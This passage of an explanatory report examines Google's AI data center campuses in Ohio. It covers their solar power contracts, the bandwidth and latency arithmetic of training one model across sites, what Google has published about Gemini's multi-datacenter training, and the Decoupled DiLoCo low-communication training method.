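The proposal is also the kind of upgrade Google had wanted PUCO to investigate in the tariff case. Google can get one without winning that argument by paying the difference itself.

### Solar contracts

Google also has two solar deals in Ohio, according to measuredai. One, with EDP Renewables, covers 500 megawatts across more than 80 projects, most of them in the state. The other is a 15-year contract with TotalEnergies for 1.5 terawatt-hours from the 49-megawatt Montpelier solar farm. The 1.5 terawatt-hours must be the total over 15 years, or about 0.1 terawatt-hours a year, since a 49-megawatt plant running day and night would produce only 0.43 terawatt-hours a year.

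If the EDP projects perform as well as Montpelier, they will produce about 1 terawatt-hour a year, bringing the total with Montpelier to about 1.1 terawatt-hours. Google's three campuses would use about 8.1 terawatt-hours a year if they ran constantly at about 930 megawatts, the facility power that Epoch AI's figures imply for autumn 2026. The solar contracts would cover about 14 percent of that, or 17 to 23 percent if the campuses draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. This assumes that Google buys all of EDP's output and that all of it counts toward Ohio. The solar farms feed the PJM grid, so at night the campuses depend on other power plants.

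## Can Google train one model across the campuses, and does it?

Google could almost certainly train one model across its Ohio campuses. They are close together, the fiber between them would cost little compared with the computers, and Google has trained Gemini, its main family of AI models, in several data centers at once since 2023. But Google doesn't mention Ohio in its accounts of that training.

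### How the training works

The usual method is synchronous data-parallel training. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has too many of them for one chip. Google therefore splits the model over the chips of a pod and puts a full copy on each of several pods. Training then repeats the same step many thousands of times:

1. Each copy processes a different part of the next batch of training data.
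2. Each copy computes a gradient, a list of the small parameter changes that would reduce its errors on that data.
3. The pods exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every copy applies the same averaged change, so all the copies are identical when the next step begins.

Only the exchange of gradients has to cross the network between pods. Chips inside a pod exchange data far more often, because each holds only a piece of the model and needs results from the others at each layer. If a model has 100 layers and needs four exchanges per layer, the 400 exchanges would add 0.2 seconds to every step at half a millisecond each, and 4.4 seconds at 11 milliseconds each. Google can therefore put whole copies of a model far apart, but it keeps the pieces of each copy in one pod.

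The method's weakness is that every copy has to wait for the slowest. Patel and colleagues point out that one chip running 10 percent slow makes the whole run 10 percent slower. In a ByteDance run they cite, useful computing fell from 40 to 30 percent of the chips' theoretical maximum as individual chips slowed down, then recovered after engineers removed those chips.

Google can use campuses of different sizes by giving each one a share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity. By Epoch AI's estimates for autumn 2026, New Albany would get 41 percent, Columbus 42 percent and Lancaster 17 percent.

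The mix of chips is more of a problem. Epoch AI estimates that New Albany alone holds TPU v5e, v5p and v6e, which run at very different speeds. A training run restricted to one generation could use only some of the region's buildings.

### What distance costs

Going by their street addresses, the three campuses are roughly 30 to 40 kilometers apart in a straight line. Light in a glass fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a round trip between two campuses takes 0.3 to 0.4 milliseconds, or about half a millisecond if the fiber follows roads. Council Bluffs, Iowa, is about 1,100 kilometers from Columbus, so a round trip between them takes at least 11 milliseconds.

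The amount of data matters more than the delay. Take a model with a trillion parameters and a gradient that uses 2 bytes for each. Every step then produces 2 terabytes of updates, or 16 terabits. According to Patel and colleagues, one pair of fibers can carry up to 25.5 terabits per second with standard equipment:

16 terabits ÷ 25.5 terabits per second ≈ 0.63 seconds

Whether this is too slow depends on how long a step takes. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a much larger run with steps of about 5 seconds and a target of keeping each exchange under 5 percent of that time. For the trillion-parameter model, Google would need three fiber pairs to meet that target with 5-second steps and thirteen with one-second steps.

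Neither number is large. Digging accounts for most of the cost of a fiber route, so companies usually lay hundreds or thousands of pairs at once. The software can also send the gradients for some layers while the chips are still working on others, so the chips spend less time waiting.

A link to Iowa would be harder to build but still cheap compared with AI data centers. Epoch AI assumes that burying fiber costs $53,000 per kilometer, so 1,100 kilometers would cost about $58 million. By Epoch AI's other estimates, Google spends that much on the buildings and chips for 1.5 megawatts of data center capacity. The route would also need amplifiers every 60 to 100 kilometers, permits in several states and a way to handle broken links.

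Patel and colleagues expect the delay, rather than bandwidth, to limit training between regions in the long term. But Epoch AI calculates that a 4,800-kilometer network linking 23 sites would add only 24 milliseconds of travel time per step, because the gradients need just one round trip. For Ohio and Iowa, Epoch AI has the stronger case. It also cites a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, close to the distance between the Ohio and Iowa campuses.

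Google's competitors are building such links too. OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5, and Microsoft advertises up to 400 terabits per second on the network between its AI data centers, according to notes on multicluster training by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. At that speed, the 2 terabytes in the example would take 0.04 seconds.

### What Google has published about Gemini

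*Gemini* (2023) describes how Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, by combining pods of 4,096 TPU v4 chips in several data centers. Google split each copy of the model across the chips within a pod and ran copies in different pods, as in the steps above. The Gemini team reported that Google's network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training, and that the largest job spent 97 percent of its time on useful new steps.

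Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told DCD that Gemini Ultra "was trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". He wouldn't say how many sites. He said Google spread the work to protect against a power failure at one site and because space and power are limited at each.

Google's newer Ohio buildings can't have contributed to this run. Gemini came out in December 2023, and Epoch AI dates the opening of the first of these buildings to January 2024. The original New Albany data center might have taken part, since Patel and colleagues reported TPU v4 chips on that campus.

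The team's later report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes synchronous training on several 8,960-chip pods of TPU v5ps, "distributed across multiple datacenters". Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each time, Google's software dropped the affected group of chips and continued with the rest, so the interruption lasted tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. The chips were computing 93.4 percent of the time.

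"Datacenters" could mean neighboring buildings or distant sites. Epoch AI reads it as two to four nearby buildings and suggests they might all have been at New Albany. It estimates that the run used 2 to 20 pods and 20 to 200 megawatts, with a central estimate of 40 megawatts, or about four pods. On the same assumptions, one 67-megawatt building at New Albany could hold nine pods. If the central estimate is right, Google didn't need several campuses to power the Gemini 2.5 run. It may have spread the run for resilience or because of where chips were available.

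Google has probably used "data center" to mean several buildings. In 2026 it described a network that joins 134,000 of its newest training chips, the TPU 8t, in "a single data center". If each chip does half as many eight-bit operations as four-bit ones, together they would have the computing capacity of about 420,000 H100s, which is more than Epoch AI estimates for the whole New Albany campus. If the Gemini team used the term in the same way, it was describing several campuses, but Google's usage doesn't settle whether it did.

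Later Gemini documents are less informative. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* states that Google trained the model on TPUs and describes TPU pods in general terms, but it doesn't give the number of pods or their location. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists an October 2026 card for Gemini 4 Argon, but such cards are short overviews and unlikely to list training sites. It is unclear whether Google trained Gemini 4 in several places.

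### The software and the network

Patel and colleagues attribute Google's ability to train across campuses to a program called MegaScaler, which they say divides a run among the pods of a campus and the campuses of a region. It works with Pathways, which lets a single program control all the chips. The Gemini team's 2023 report partly confirms this. It describes Pathways and a component called MegaScale, which schedules data exchanges to overlap with computing, but it doesn't mention campuses or regions.

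Patel and colleagues also suggest that Google could connect Ohio to Iowa and Nebraska and use several gigawatts to train one model. The arithmetic above supports this possibility.

In April 2026 Google announced Virgo, the network that joins the 134,000 chips. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, added that Google can connect more than a million TPUs across multiple sites into one training cluster. They didn't report a training run of that size.

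A million TPU 8t chips would have about four times the computing capacity Epoch AI estimates for all three Ohio campuses in autumn 2026, so a cluster that large would have to include other regions.

Virgo covers only the connections within a data center. Google links sites through an older network called Jupiter, which it uses to extend "very large training runs" over multiple sites, according to Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*. Their wording suggests that Google already does this, although they name no model or location. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, credit the million-chip scale to Pathways and JAX, Google's programming framework for AI.

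### Training with fewer exchanges

Google is also working on a method that needs much less communication, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026). The method divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model on its own data and never waits for the others. A coordinating program, the syncer, merges the copies piece by piece.

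In the experiments, the researchers split the model into 24 fragments and merged one at each step, so each was merged once every 24 steps. The syncer could proceed with a single learner but waited briefly for others when there was time. It gave more weight to learners that had processed more data. When a learner failed, the others continued, and the failed learner could later rejoin by copying a healthy learner's state.

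The researchers calculated that a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centers would need 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth with ordinary training and 0.84 with the new method, assuming one-second steps and chips that compute 95 percent of the time. Of that reduction, a factor of 24 comes from sending a twenty-fourth of the model at a time, and another factor of 4 comes from compressing each number from 16 bits to 4. In the trillion-parameter example, these two savings would cut the transfer over one fiber pair from 0.63 seconds to about 7 milliseconds per step.

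The announcement of the method by Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, also compares how much time the chips spend on useful work when hardware keeps failing. It gives 88 percent for the new method and 27 percent for ordinary training. These results come from a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. The 27 percent is for a system that stops whenever a chip fails. Google's software for Gemini 2.5 could already drop failed chips and carry on, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column of this table:

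| Simulated chips | Ordinary training | Ordinary training that drops failed chips | Decoupled DiLoCo, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The assumed rate of one failure per chip per year looks realistic. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Gemini 2.5 used four pods, which would have had about four failures an hour at that rate. This fits the Gemini team's statement that failures happened "multiple times per hour".

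Google researchers have also tested the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training. That speedup would not carry over to Ohio, because the researchers gave both methods only the minimum bandwidth available. They call the comparison "somewhat contrived", since a company planning a large run would reserve enough bandwidth in advance.

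In the announcement's comparison, models trained with the new method scored slightly lower on benchmarks, averaging 64.1 percent against 64.4 percent for ordinary training. However, the published comparisons only cover models of up to 9 billion parameters, and Google presents the method as one of several it is exploring for future models.

For the Ohio campuses, being able to mix chips would matter more than saving bandwidth. In one experiment the researchers combined TPU v5p and v6e, with the slowest learners 18 percent behind the fastest, and then added further variation in speed. The chips did useful work 84 percent of the time when every learner had to wait for the rest, and 100 percent without that requirement, with about the same test scores. Google could use this approach to train one model across the older and newer Ohio buildings. It would also make the short distances between them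 less of an advantage.

### What is known about Ohio

Google does not name a state when it describes Gemini's training, Virgo or the DiLoCo experiments. The closest it comes is placing one of the eight learners in the 12-billion-parameter run in "the Midwest", which could mean Ohio or Iowa.

The newsletter measuredai makes the most definite claim, calling New Albany and Columbus the primary training sites for current Gemini models, but it gives no checkable source for this. It also says Google's technology allows Gemini training to span Columbus, Iowa and Nebraska. Patel and colleagues had described three of the four components it lists (MegaScaler, Pathways and the optical equipment) in 2024, so the newsletter may well have presented their suggestion as fact.

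Epoch AI more cautiously labels Google DeepMind's use of the two campuses "speculative". It has good reason to suspect that Gemini is trained there, because Ohio has one of Google's two largest known concentrations of TPUs, and New Albany probably holds the type that Google used for Gemini 2.5. But satellite images can't show whether a building is used to train Gemini, answer users' questions or run a cloud customer's software.

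Even a statement from Google that it trains Gemini in Ohio would not prove that it links the campuses. Developers now use much of their computing power for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Epoch AI notes that separate sites can produce those attempts largely independently. Lancaster could contribute to a Gemini model in this way without exchanging gradients with New Albany.
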